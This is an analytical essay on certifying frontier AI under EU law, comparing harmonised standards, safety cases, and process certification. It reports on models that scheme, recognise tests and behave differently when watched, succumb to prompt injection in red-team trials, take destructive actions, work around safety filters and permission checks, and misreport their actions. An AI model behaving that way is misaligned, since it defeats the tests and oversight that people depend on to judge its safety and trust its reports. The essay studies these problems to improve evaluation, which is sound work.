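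Roberts and Ziosi can reply that a specification would cover what a formal standard leaves out, and that the legal duty to evaluate applies even without a standard. Trout and colleagues warn that legislators who give a standard legal force too early may lock in one that companies can easily game or that has little to do with risk. I find this convincing as a case against a premature standard.

It addresses the concern about danger less well, because nobody has to follow a specification that no law refers to, and a company can choose the least strict one available.

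### Doing without the presumption

Without a harmonised standard, the provider of a frontier model has less protection if the Commission questions its work. For example, a company might run every test in a respected specification before release, and six months later researchers might find a dangerous ability that the tests missed. If the company had followed a cited standard covering those tests, the Commission would have to show that the company's testing fell short of the law. Without one, the Commission can ask why the company still relies on the old tests. It has also been able to impose fines since August 2026.

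Companies that sign the Code lose less, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep their commitments. The public also gains, since officials can respond to new evidence without first overturning a presumption. That seems a reasonable exchange for a technology that changes this fast, though companies with large legal departments can bear the loss more easily.

EU law may come to offer something in between. The Commission can already give a code general validity across the EU, or adopt its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or insufficient, according to the Portuguese government overview *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*. The Commission's October 2026 proposal for new standardisation rules would go further, allowing wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions and letting other standards organisations contribute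 when a need is urgent or highly specialised, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

If a cited standard refers to one dated version of an outside test, the test is frozen again. If it refers to whatever version is current, a private body can change what the law requires in practice, possibly without the Commission's review. Trout and colleagues describe a proposal that avoids part of this problem. A government would license private organisations to write tests and audit products against them, and could revoke those licences. A product that passed would earn its developer a legal presumption. The organisations could update their tests as often as they liked, but officials would need enough expertise of their own to notice when the tests no longer worked well.

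## The view that safety must be shown for each model

A general test is the same for every model, however often its owner updates it. Some researchers, many of them safety engineers, doubt that any general document can certify a frontier model, because safety depends on what that particular model can do, what safeguards surround it and what people use it for. The same model might be harmless as a homework helper but dangerous once a company connects it to the controls of a power station. In their view, the developer has to show that the model is safe in its actual use, and should do so with a safety case.

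### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. In a safety case, a company argues in writing that its own plant, platform or aircraft meets a goal set by law. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and in 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them.

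A safety case starts from a top claim, for example that a model will not cause a defined harm in a defined use. The author breaks this claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and supports each with evidence and an argument for why the evidence is enough. The author also states the assumptions and lists defeaters, which are doubts or findings that would break a step in the argument.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The case's main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need two abilities to do this: the stealth of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, or knowledge of what it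 is and where it is running. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both, though lacking either would be enough. The conclusion follows if both premises hold, so critics can focus on whether such harm requires these abilities and whether the model lacks them.

Authors can keep defeaters in a table, next to the claim each one threatens. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes such a table for a company called RobotCorp. One entry, marked "acknowledged, unresolved", is that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond. Another is that nobody derived the case's target of 1 in 10,000. Readers can see at once where the argument is weak, but they can't determine from the table alone how many unresolved defeaters are too many.

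### A worked example

Suppose a company claims that its model gives no meaningful help to an untrained person who wants to break into a hospital's computer network. The company has to define "meaningful help", and it chooses an increase of more than five percentage points in the share of untrained people who succeed in a realistic exercise. It sells the model through an app and through an interface for software developers.

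It recruits 200 untrained volunteers. Half use the model with its refusals switched off, and half use only a search engine. Six of the 100 with the model break into a mock hospital network, compared with four of the 100 without it. The difference of two percentage points is within the limit, though a trial this small cannot rule out a larger effect. The argument also needs sub-claims that the volunteers resemble the people in the claim, that the mock network is as hard to enter as a real one, and that the trial measured the model's full ability. It assumes that users get only text from the model and type every command themselves.

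A month after release, somebody publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that stops the model from refusing. The company can leave its case unchanged, because the volunteers in the trial already had a model that did not refuse. Then outside researchers release a free program that connects the model to ordinary hacking tools and lets it keep trying until something works. When they repeat the trial with this program, 31 of 100 untrained volunteers get in. The company has not retrained the model or changed how it sells it. But its case assumed that users would have to type the commands themselves. That is no longer true, so the company must reopen the case. It could restrict the developer interface, or add safeguards and argue that they are strong enough. If it relies on safeguards, the next jailbreak could undermine its case.

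The company ran a trial with untrained volunteers before the launch. If a standard had required only that trial, the company would still meet it after the researchers published their result.

### What current frontier cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, mainly object that developers usually build a frontier model first and then argue from tests that it is safe to release. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. In a safety case for a frontier model, the developer mostly argues that it looked for problems and found none. It says little about earlier choices, such as which data to remove before training or whether to build a riskier type of model at all.

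Feakins and colleagues also criticise how some safety cases are constructed. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also question how harm is defined. One influential framework counts only catastrophes, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and they ask when a badly specified goal would begin to count, since the harm it does may be small or great.

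They propose a safety case that begins before training and continues until the developer retires the model. The developer identifies hazards, removes the ones it can, reduces the others, and records what it did. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept what remains. In their example, the hazard is that the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This hazard comes from training data too vast to clean completely, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse. Because that works imperfectly, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The risk owner may also have to accept some flattery of users as a side effect of the human feedback.

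This is a sensible order of work, but the example doesn't estimate how much each step reduces the risk. The comparison with aerospace also has a weak point, because an engineer can calculate the effect of a thicker wing spar, whereas a developer learns the effect of filtering training data largely by testing the finished model. A case that covers a model's whole life would show how much care the developer took, but much of its conclusion would still depend on tests.

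Such a case also has to draw on risk management, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies unsolved problems at all five stages of that process. At the planning stage, a company should decide how much risk is acceptable. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which don't establish how likely it is to cause harm. When they identify risks, they pay more attention to the model's abilities than to the tools and access that make those abilities dangerous, as in the hospital example.

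During analysis, evaluators may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will have, and researchers have no agreed way to combine test results, usage data and incident reports into one estimate. The next stage, evaluation, means deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Some companies treat a threshold as a reason to stop, while others treat it as a signal to add safeguards, and their policies seldom explain how to add up different risks. Many safeguards used in the last stage, mitigation, are fragile. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

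Ziosi and colleagues also question the safety case itself, because engineers designed it for mature systems and it is less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. It can't rule out dangers that its author never thought of, so it may give false comfort. This warning is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to a fixed standard, whose writers have to imagine the dangers before the model exists.

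### Does the argument about fundamental rights apply to safety?

In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell make a stricter argument against certification, on legal grounds. They argue that no technical standard can certify that an AI system respects fundamental rights, because whether a system violates a right depends on the context and a court has to decide. Measures of fairness also conflict. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending in the United States, penalised African-Americans by one measure but was fair by another.

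Suppose two face recognition systems are tested on four groups of equal size. One has an error rate of 4 per cent for every group, and the other has 1 per cent for three groups and 13 per cent for the fourth. A standard that caps the average error rate at 4 per cent would pass both. A committee could instead cap the error rate for any one group, but it would be deciding how much discrimination to tolerate, which Gornet and Maxwell consider legally unacceptable. They would let standards define the measures and make companies disclose the results, but leave regulators and judges to decide whether those results are acceptable.

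Ziosi and colleagues treat safety differently from discrimination, since product standards often set safety thresholds, such as those for fire resistance. Societies also accept numerical limits on the risk of death. In the British nuclear industry, they report, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. It is hard to imagine a court accepting a similar figure for racial discrimination. The argument that a threshold is wrong in principle therefore doesn't apply to safety.

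The practical difficulty does apply to AI. Gornet and Maxwell think performance thresholds are nearly impossible to set for AI systems today because the results depend heavily on the situation and the training data. Someone also has to decide which harms count as severe. Google DeepMind has written that society, not the company, should decide this, and its safety case did not define the term. Barrett and colleagues had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. A standards committee has no better mandate than a company to set that threshold, but a legislature does, and it could set one for all models without waiting for a court case.

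### Developers as authors of their own cases

A company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in concluding that it is safe. Barrett and colleagues wanted to find out what outsiders could add. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson as probably the most high-profile critic of safety cases. Barrett and colleagues followed her advice and tried to show that the system was unsafe.

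They praised Google DeepMind for writing a clear case and publishing the tests, but they couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on release or had written it only as research. The case covered "internal deployment" but didn't define the term, which could have meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also included no argument about what would make it invalid, even though it relied on the model lacking some abilities that developers are working to improve.

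The reviewers also disputed the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers. In 2012 an erroneous software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. Each incident required only one accepted change. These examples are useful, but Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, and both events were accidents, which a case about scheming may not have been meant to cover. The reviewers' finding about the tests is more damaging, because they saw moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on the chosen tasks but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

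Another team might have judged the case differently, because reviewers of frontier safety cases have no shared criteria. Barrett and colleagues took theirs from other safety-critical industries and applied the rigour suited to a release decision, which may be too strict for a research paper. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar gap for those who write safety cases, noting that a carmaker can derive safety requirements from established standards, but a frontier developer largely has to invent its own.

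### The Nimrod safety case

An established standard does not guarantee a good safety case either. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

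The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the aircraft's original manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the crews and engineers at its base, very few of whom knew it existed. He said it was signed off during a slide presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, still lacked proper controls. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so work on the safety case became a tick-box exercise.

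Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He judged that a competent one would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended that the armed services write the cases themselves, with a major role for frontline staff, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. According to Feakins and colleagues, however, the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases as a method. His judgement about the Nimrod also concerns a single accident. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis* treats it as an open research question how far, and in what circumstances, safety cases do what people need from them.

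For the Nimrod, his advice to write safety cases in-house meant moving the work from the manufacturer to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, so it need not conflict with the complaint that AI developers write their own. A frontier developer is the manufacturer, and it also operates the model when its own staff use it. Nobody else knows the model as well, so the developer probably has to write the case. Reviewers then have to provide the protection, and they need criteria for judging the case.

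### Standards for the case itself

British regulators have turned the lessons of the Nimrod into guidance. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a guide for its inspectors with appendices on common problems in safety cases and on the shortcomings that Haddon-Cave found. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) covers the same pitfalls in a chapter of its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*. The SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) is for people who write, review or approve cases in any sector.

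A standard could do the same for frontier models, and the recommendations of Barrett and colleagues would make a good first draft. The developer would have to state which decision the case supports, define the harm, and describe the system and its surroundings. The developer would also have to state how long the case stays valid, what would invalidate it, and why any remaining defeaters are acceptable. These requirements, like the process rules, don't depend on a particular test. Feakins and colleagues would object if a committee turned particular safety arguments into fixed rules, because an argument has to fit the system it covers.

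Such a standard would bring this view close to the process view. Bisconti and Galisai also want a safety case, and Barrett and colleagues insist that testing the product is not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. The remaining disagreement is about what a company should gain by following the standard. If a correctly structured case earned a presumption of conformity, officials would have to start by assuming that its argument was adequate. Haddon-Cave's speech contains a warning about this from the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was good enough.

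EU law already allows developers to use safety cases without that presumption. Signatories of the Code of Practice must explain in a model report why they went ahead with a release, and other providers could use a safety case to defend their own method under Article 55(2). One round of proper assessment took Barrett and colleagues about four person-months. If the Commission gave ten models a year two rounds each, it would need 80 person-months, or about seven full-time reviewers. The EU could easily afford seven salaries, but it would be harder to find people with the right skills and to persuade developers to wait for their reviews.

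## What passing a standard shows about how a model behaves

Checking whether a model has passed a standard takes far less time than reviewing a safety case written for that model alone, so an authority with few reviewers has good reason to prefer the standard. How much it learns from a pass depends on how often unsafe models also pass, and certificates do not include that rate.

### How far a pass should raise confidence

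Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, turns that number into a degree of confidence:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

The bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that a model is safe given that it has passed. P(safe) is the prior, the probability an official would have assigned before seeing the result.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an official thinks that 70 per cent of new frontier models are safe, meaning they will do no serious harm in their first year, and that 95 per cent of safe models pass the test. By her estimates, 700 out of 1,000 models are safe and 665 of those pass. If 10 per cent of the 300 unsafe models, or 30, also pass, then 695 models are certified and about 96 per cent of them are safe. The table shows the same calculation for weaker tests.

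| Unsafe models that pass | Models that pass, of 1,000 | Chance that a passing model is safe | Chance that a failing model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 695 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 845 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 950 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the bottom row, the official ends up with the same estimate she started with. The test and the certificate are the same in all three rows, so she can't tell from either of them which row she is in. In the middle row, a failure is still strong evidence of danger, so a regulator could sensibly keep an ageing test to catch unsafe models but stop treating a pass as proof that a model is safe.

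Measuring how often unsafe models pass requires models that are known to be unsafe. Researchers make these on purpose and call them model organisms. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) mentions several, including models with hidden objectives and one that writes its code differently when it classifies a task as a test. A standards body could run its test on such models and count how many pass. The count would be only a rough guide, because planted faults may be easier or harder to detect than accidental ones.

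### Why unsafe models pass more often as a test gets older

An unsafe design can become much more likely to pass a standard without anyone cheating, because developers train many variants of a model and drop the ones that do badly in tests. If each variant of an unsafe design has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of nine passes is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent. With 29 variants it is above 95 per cent. Real variants resemble each other, so a developer would need more of them to reach these figures. Developers also study the failures and train against them, which is more effective than picking the luckiest variant.

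Tests also leak into training data, because researchers publish them on the internet and developers train on text from it. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, though the best models of the time showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. Safety tests can leak less directly, through papers that describe how they work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that knowledge of tests learned in training may make a model act more safely, even if the model never mentions being tested.

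A fixed set of attacks is especially likely to make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how large this effect can be in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a file or a web page. Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 2.68 per cent of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, which succeeded in 90.93 per cent of its attempts on the same scenarios.

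The models' ranking also changed. Opus 5 resisted the first attacker better than Fable 5.1, which gave way in 9.26 per cent of attempts, but it gave way to the second more often, at 90.93 per cent against 56.87 per cent for Fable 5.1. A standard that allowed the first attacker to succeed in at most 5 per cent of attempts would have passed Opus 5 and failed Fable 5.1. Extra detectors cut the 90.93 per cent to 18.21, and Anthropic considers the set-up very generous to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know their exact target or get 200 attempts, so these figures don't estimate the risk in use.

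The figures for Fable 5.1 also reflect the behaviour of an older model, Opus 4.8, which received any request that a filter classified as being about hacking. That happened to 95 per cent of the answered requests in the first test, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. A certificate for Fable 5.1 would therefore have been based mostly on the behaviour of Opus 4.8.

### What researchers know about models that recognise tests

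If a model can distinguish tests from real use, it could behave well in tests and badly in use, and better test questions would not help much. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how easily a model can make this distinction. They collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in traditional tests and in real ChatGPT conversations, then had separate copies of the model classify them. Depending on the kind of test, the copies labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. They relied mostly on the format, such as an exam-style question.

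Without being asked, a model mentions that it is being tested much less often than it can recognise a test when asked. In alignment tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples, depending on the test. In real use, the figure was 0.018 per cent.

Smaller models are worse at telling tests from real conversations. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, examined 37 models with public weights and found that 24 could do it better than chance. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.714, and people score 0.819. They then used prompts that separated format from purpose, such as real requests laid out like benchmark questions. The best score fell to 0.622,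 and two models that had done well fell to about 0.5 because they had been recognising the layout.

It is much less clear whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Nayan and colleagues also sent harmful requests to 35 models, which complied with 18.0 per cent of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the request included a remark that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 per cent when it included a remark that the situation was real. If models behaved well only for examiners, the second remark should not have made them more careful. Perhaps any hint that the answer matters makes models more careful. Calling the request hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

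*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes other experiments that conflict. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions, but Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open models.

An evaluator can't settle whether a model has noticed a test by checking whether it mentions the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the internal activity and answers of six open models. For every model, a simple classifier could use the internal activity to separate tests from ordinary chats, with a best score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which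 answers would show it. Part of that signal may again come from layout, since the tests were benchmark questions and the comparison was casual chat. Still, a model's not mentioning a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed it, and that evidence will get weaker if models write out less of their reasoning.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model made significantly more such remarks than earlier models. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words.

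Developers can at least measure how artificial their tests look. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so on prompts from real use. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes remarked, reasonably, that the user was attempting a jailbreak. A standard could require this comparison for every safety test without specifying which tests a developer must run. But a low rate would be weak evidence that the tests look realistic if the model recognizes tests without mentioning it.

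All this makes it uncertain how often unsafe models pass, but it doesn't show that they pass often. An official in the example wouldn't know whether her certificate meant a probability of 0.96 or 0.79.

### What 3,000 clean tests can rule out

Tests can miss a rare fault even in a model that never recognises a test. If the model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p compatible with passing every test, at 95 per cent confidence. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

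After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If people hold a million conversations a day with the model, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. To show that a failure happens no more than once in 10 million conversations, an evaluator would need 30 million tests without a failure.

Those figures assume ideal conditions. If the 3,000 tests are rewordings of 30 scenarios, and a model that handles one wording usually handles the rest, the evaluator has closer to 30 tests, and the bound is about 3/30, or 10 per cent. If the program that grades the answers misses half of the failures, the bound doubles. The bound also applies only to situations like those in the tests, and running more of the same tests doesn't change that.

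Williams and colleagues tried to fix this problem by testing models on real conversations. They take conversations with an existing model, keep everything up to a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often it misbehaves, publish or record that rate as a forecast, and count again in real use after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. Where they could compare it with a traditional set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92 per cent of the time and the prompts were right 54 per cent of the time.

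The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their simulation and the live product, which they think engineers can reduce.

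They also warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is 1 − e^(−0.1), or under 10 per cent. But for common faults, simulation gives better evidence than a fixed set of questions, and the developer finds out afterwards how wrong the simulation was. A standard could prescribe the procedure and require developers to publish the errors, while the conversations changed with every model.

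### Cars and cigarettes

Regulators have dealt before with products that perform differently in use than in tests. From the 1990s until 2017, carmakers in the EU measured fuel use and carbon dioxide on the New European Driving Cycle, a laboratory run of about 20 minutes with gentle acceleration. In its 2018 report *From Laboratory to Road*, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with records from hundreds of thousands of drivers. It found that new cars in 2001 emitted about 8 per cent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, and new cars in 2017 emitted 39 per cent more. The cycle had hardly changed, but manufacturers had learned to use its tolerances, often lawfully, for example in how they prepared the car and measured its rolling resistance.

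In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in diesel cars and found that two Volkswagens emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The following year the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software detected the official test and turned on the full emission controls only during it. The company had sold about 11 million cars with such software, all of them models that had passed the test.

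The slow drift came from optimising for a known test, so the EU introduced a more demanding test cycle. The software reacted to the test itself, so the EU added road tests that the software could not easily distinguish from ordinary journeys. New cars now also record their fuel use. In 2024 the Commission reported from those records that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about a fifth more fuel than the new official figures. Because officials had kept measuring, they knew that the better test had narrowed the gap but not closed it.

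A test can mislead even when the thing being tested can't react to it, as happened with cigarettes. EU law limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, and names ISO standards for measuring them. Under the ISO method, a machine takes one small puff a minute and leaves the tiny holes in the filter open, so air dilutes the smoke. Smokers draw harder, and their lips and fingers cover many of the holes. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking and other organisations argued that the cigarettes on sale exceeded the limits when people smoked them.

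The Court of Justice decided the case, *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20), in February 2022. It held that the directive required the ISO method and that this rule was valid. It added that the standards could not bind the general public, because the EU had not published them in its Official Journal, but could bind tobacco companies that had access to them. For those companies, the machine's reading was therefore the legal measure of a cigarette's tar, regardless of how much tar smokers inhaled.

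Both problems can arise with frontier models. Like the software in the cars, a model may respond to signs that it is being tested. Like the smoking machine, a test of single questions may leave out what users do, such as arguing with the model for an hour or connecting it to other programs. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise the test, but a model can learn to do so without anyone intending it, so investigators may find no such instruction and no one to blame.

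### What the coming standards on accuracy and robustness would show

The same question will soon arise for the high-risk track, whose standards on accuracy and robustness are in preparation. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) starts with an app said to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. If 2 people in every 1,000 have melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" is also right 99.8 per cent of the time, but it misses every patient who has the disease. A provider has to choose which errors to count, how to weigh them, whom to test on and where to set the pass mark, and each choice determines who bears the consequences of the mistakes.

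Like the Joint Research Centre, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standard to leave the most important of those choices to providers. Seeing the provider's reasons would still help an inspector, who can challenge a bad reason more easily than a bare number. But two apps could both meet the standard and still differ widely in how many cancers they miss.

Robustness raises the same difficulty. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can call a system robust without saying which part of its performance must stay stable and against which disturbances. For example, a program that reads medical scans might work on a different make of scanner but fail on patients with a second illness. When they wrote, the EU had adopted one international document on robustness, which only gives an overview of methods for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues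 propose adding standards for each field of use and a shared, regularly updated collection of tests. This is close to what Bisconti and Galisai propose and just as hard to extend to frontier models.

### What Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A pure process standard avoids these choices because it doesn't measure the product. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its work with AI. The organisation plans, acts, checks the result, makes corrections and repeats the cycle. ISO (2023) presents this as a way to manage risks across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

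Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman, an accredited certification body, had certified it to this standard. It called the certificate independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The elements it listed included testing "to verify systems behave as intended". An auditor of a management system checks only that the company has a process for such tests and follows it, but readers could easily think that Schellman had verified the behaviour itself.

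Anthropic's certificate has attested the same thing while its models have become much less likely to fail a safety test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports how often models took destructive actions when tested in a live computer system. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 25.0 per cent of cases, Opus 4.6 in 8.2 per cent and Mythos Preview in 0.8 per cent. Anthropic already had the certificate when it released Opus 4.5, and still lists it among the credentials for its commercial products.

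Not every measure improved. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions broke the rules. In September the company estimated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. Anthropic chose the tests and reported the results itself, but an official would learn far more about the models from these reports than from the certificate.

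ISO/IEC 42001 was never meant to rate models, so it would be a mistake to treat the certificate as a test result. Ziosi and colleagues add that the standard mainly addresses narrow AI, built for one kind of task. By Bayes' rule, the certificate is evidence that a model is safe only if the makers of safe models get certified more often than the makers of unsafe ones. Any well-organised developer can probably get certified, so the two rates may be close. The same reasoning applies to EN 18286, although that standard ties more of its evidence to particular systems.

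### Whether good process makes faults easier to find

Supporters of process standards can answer that Anthropic knew about these faults because it had looked for them. In one example from the September card, some training exercises in which the model operated a computer had accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details, and the model then behaved similarly in exercises outside the training set. Staff audited every exercise of that kind and removed the faulty ones from future training. ISO/IEC 42001 describes this cycle of checking and correcting. A company without records of its training exercises might never have found the cause.

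The same card also contains contrary evidence. Anthropic states that outside evaluators caught the recent incidents and that its internal tests missed them. It also admits that its automated audit has only thin coverage of very long tasks and groups of cooperating agents. The card doesn't show whether the ISO standard helped staff find the faults they did catch, since Anthropic was already testing its models before it was certified.

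Software engineering offers better evidence, because companies have counted software defects for decades. In 2000 Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter studied 30 products from one large firm, whose processes outside assessors had rated for maturity. A 1 per cent rise in maturity was associated with a rise of about 1.6 per cent in quality, measured by how few defects the code contained. In 2012 Harter, Slaughter and Chris Kemerer examined more than 7,000 defects and found that severe defects were also less likely when processes were more mature. These results support process standards, but they come mostly from comparisons over time, and a firm that improves its processes may be hiring better engineers in the same years.

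Studies of safety-critical software are less encouraging. Aviation rules divide software into levels by how much harm a failure could do, and require more checks at the higher levels. In 2003 Andy German of the British company QinetiQ reported that an analysis of code from a military transport aircraft had found no discernible difference in faults between the two strictest levels. This suggests that beyond a certain point more procedure may not make software safer. It doesn't show that process is useless, since the analysis covered a single aircraft and both levels are strict. A US National Research Council committee chaired by Daniel Jackson reviewed the field in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It thought a rigorous process was necessary but also wanted developers to state what their software would do and support that with direct evidence.

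The favourable studies also depend on agreement about what counts as a defect, which alignment lacks. Programmers and testers can usually agree that a program has crashed or given the wrong total, so defects can be counted and a better process visibly reduces them. Two evaluators may not agree on whether a model deceived a user or misunderstood the question. Good process probably helps a frontier developer find the faults it has already learned to define, and helps much less with the others.

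An official could get some idea of how many faults a company's process misses by comparing two searches. Software engineers have done this since the 1990s with a method that biologists use to count fish. If the company's staff find *a* faults, independent outsiders find *b*, and *c* faults are on both lists, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *c*. For example, if staff find 40, outsiders find 30 and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. The two teams have found 46 different faults, so about 4 remain. If only 6 faults are on both lists, the estimate rises to 200, and the teams have found just 64. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both teams run the same published benchmarks, their lists will overlap heavily and the model will appear to have fewer faults than it does.

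## How far standards fall behind while they are written

Officials learn less from a test once developers have had time to train against it, so it matters how old a standard is when the Commission cites it. The Commission cited EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, about 41 months after requesting it, and the other standards are later still.

### From the request to the first citation

The European Commission sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and wanted all the standards by April 2025. The AI Act was still a proposal, and the EU did not publish the final text until July 2024, so the drafting committee, JTC 21, spent 14 months writing standards for a law that could change. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its review of the drafts in February 2025, two months before the deadline, also found problems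 with their structure, their scope and how they fitted together.

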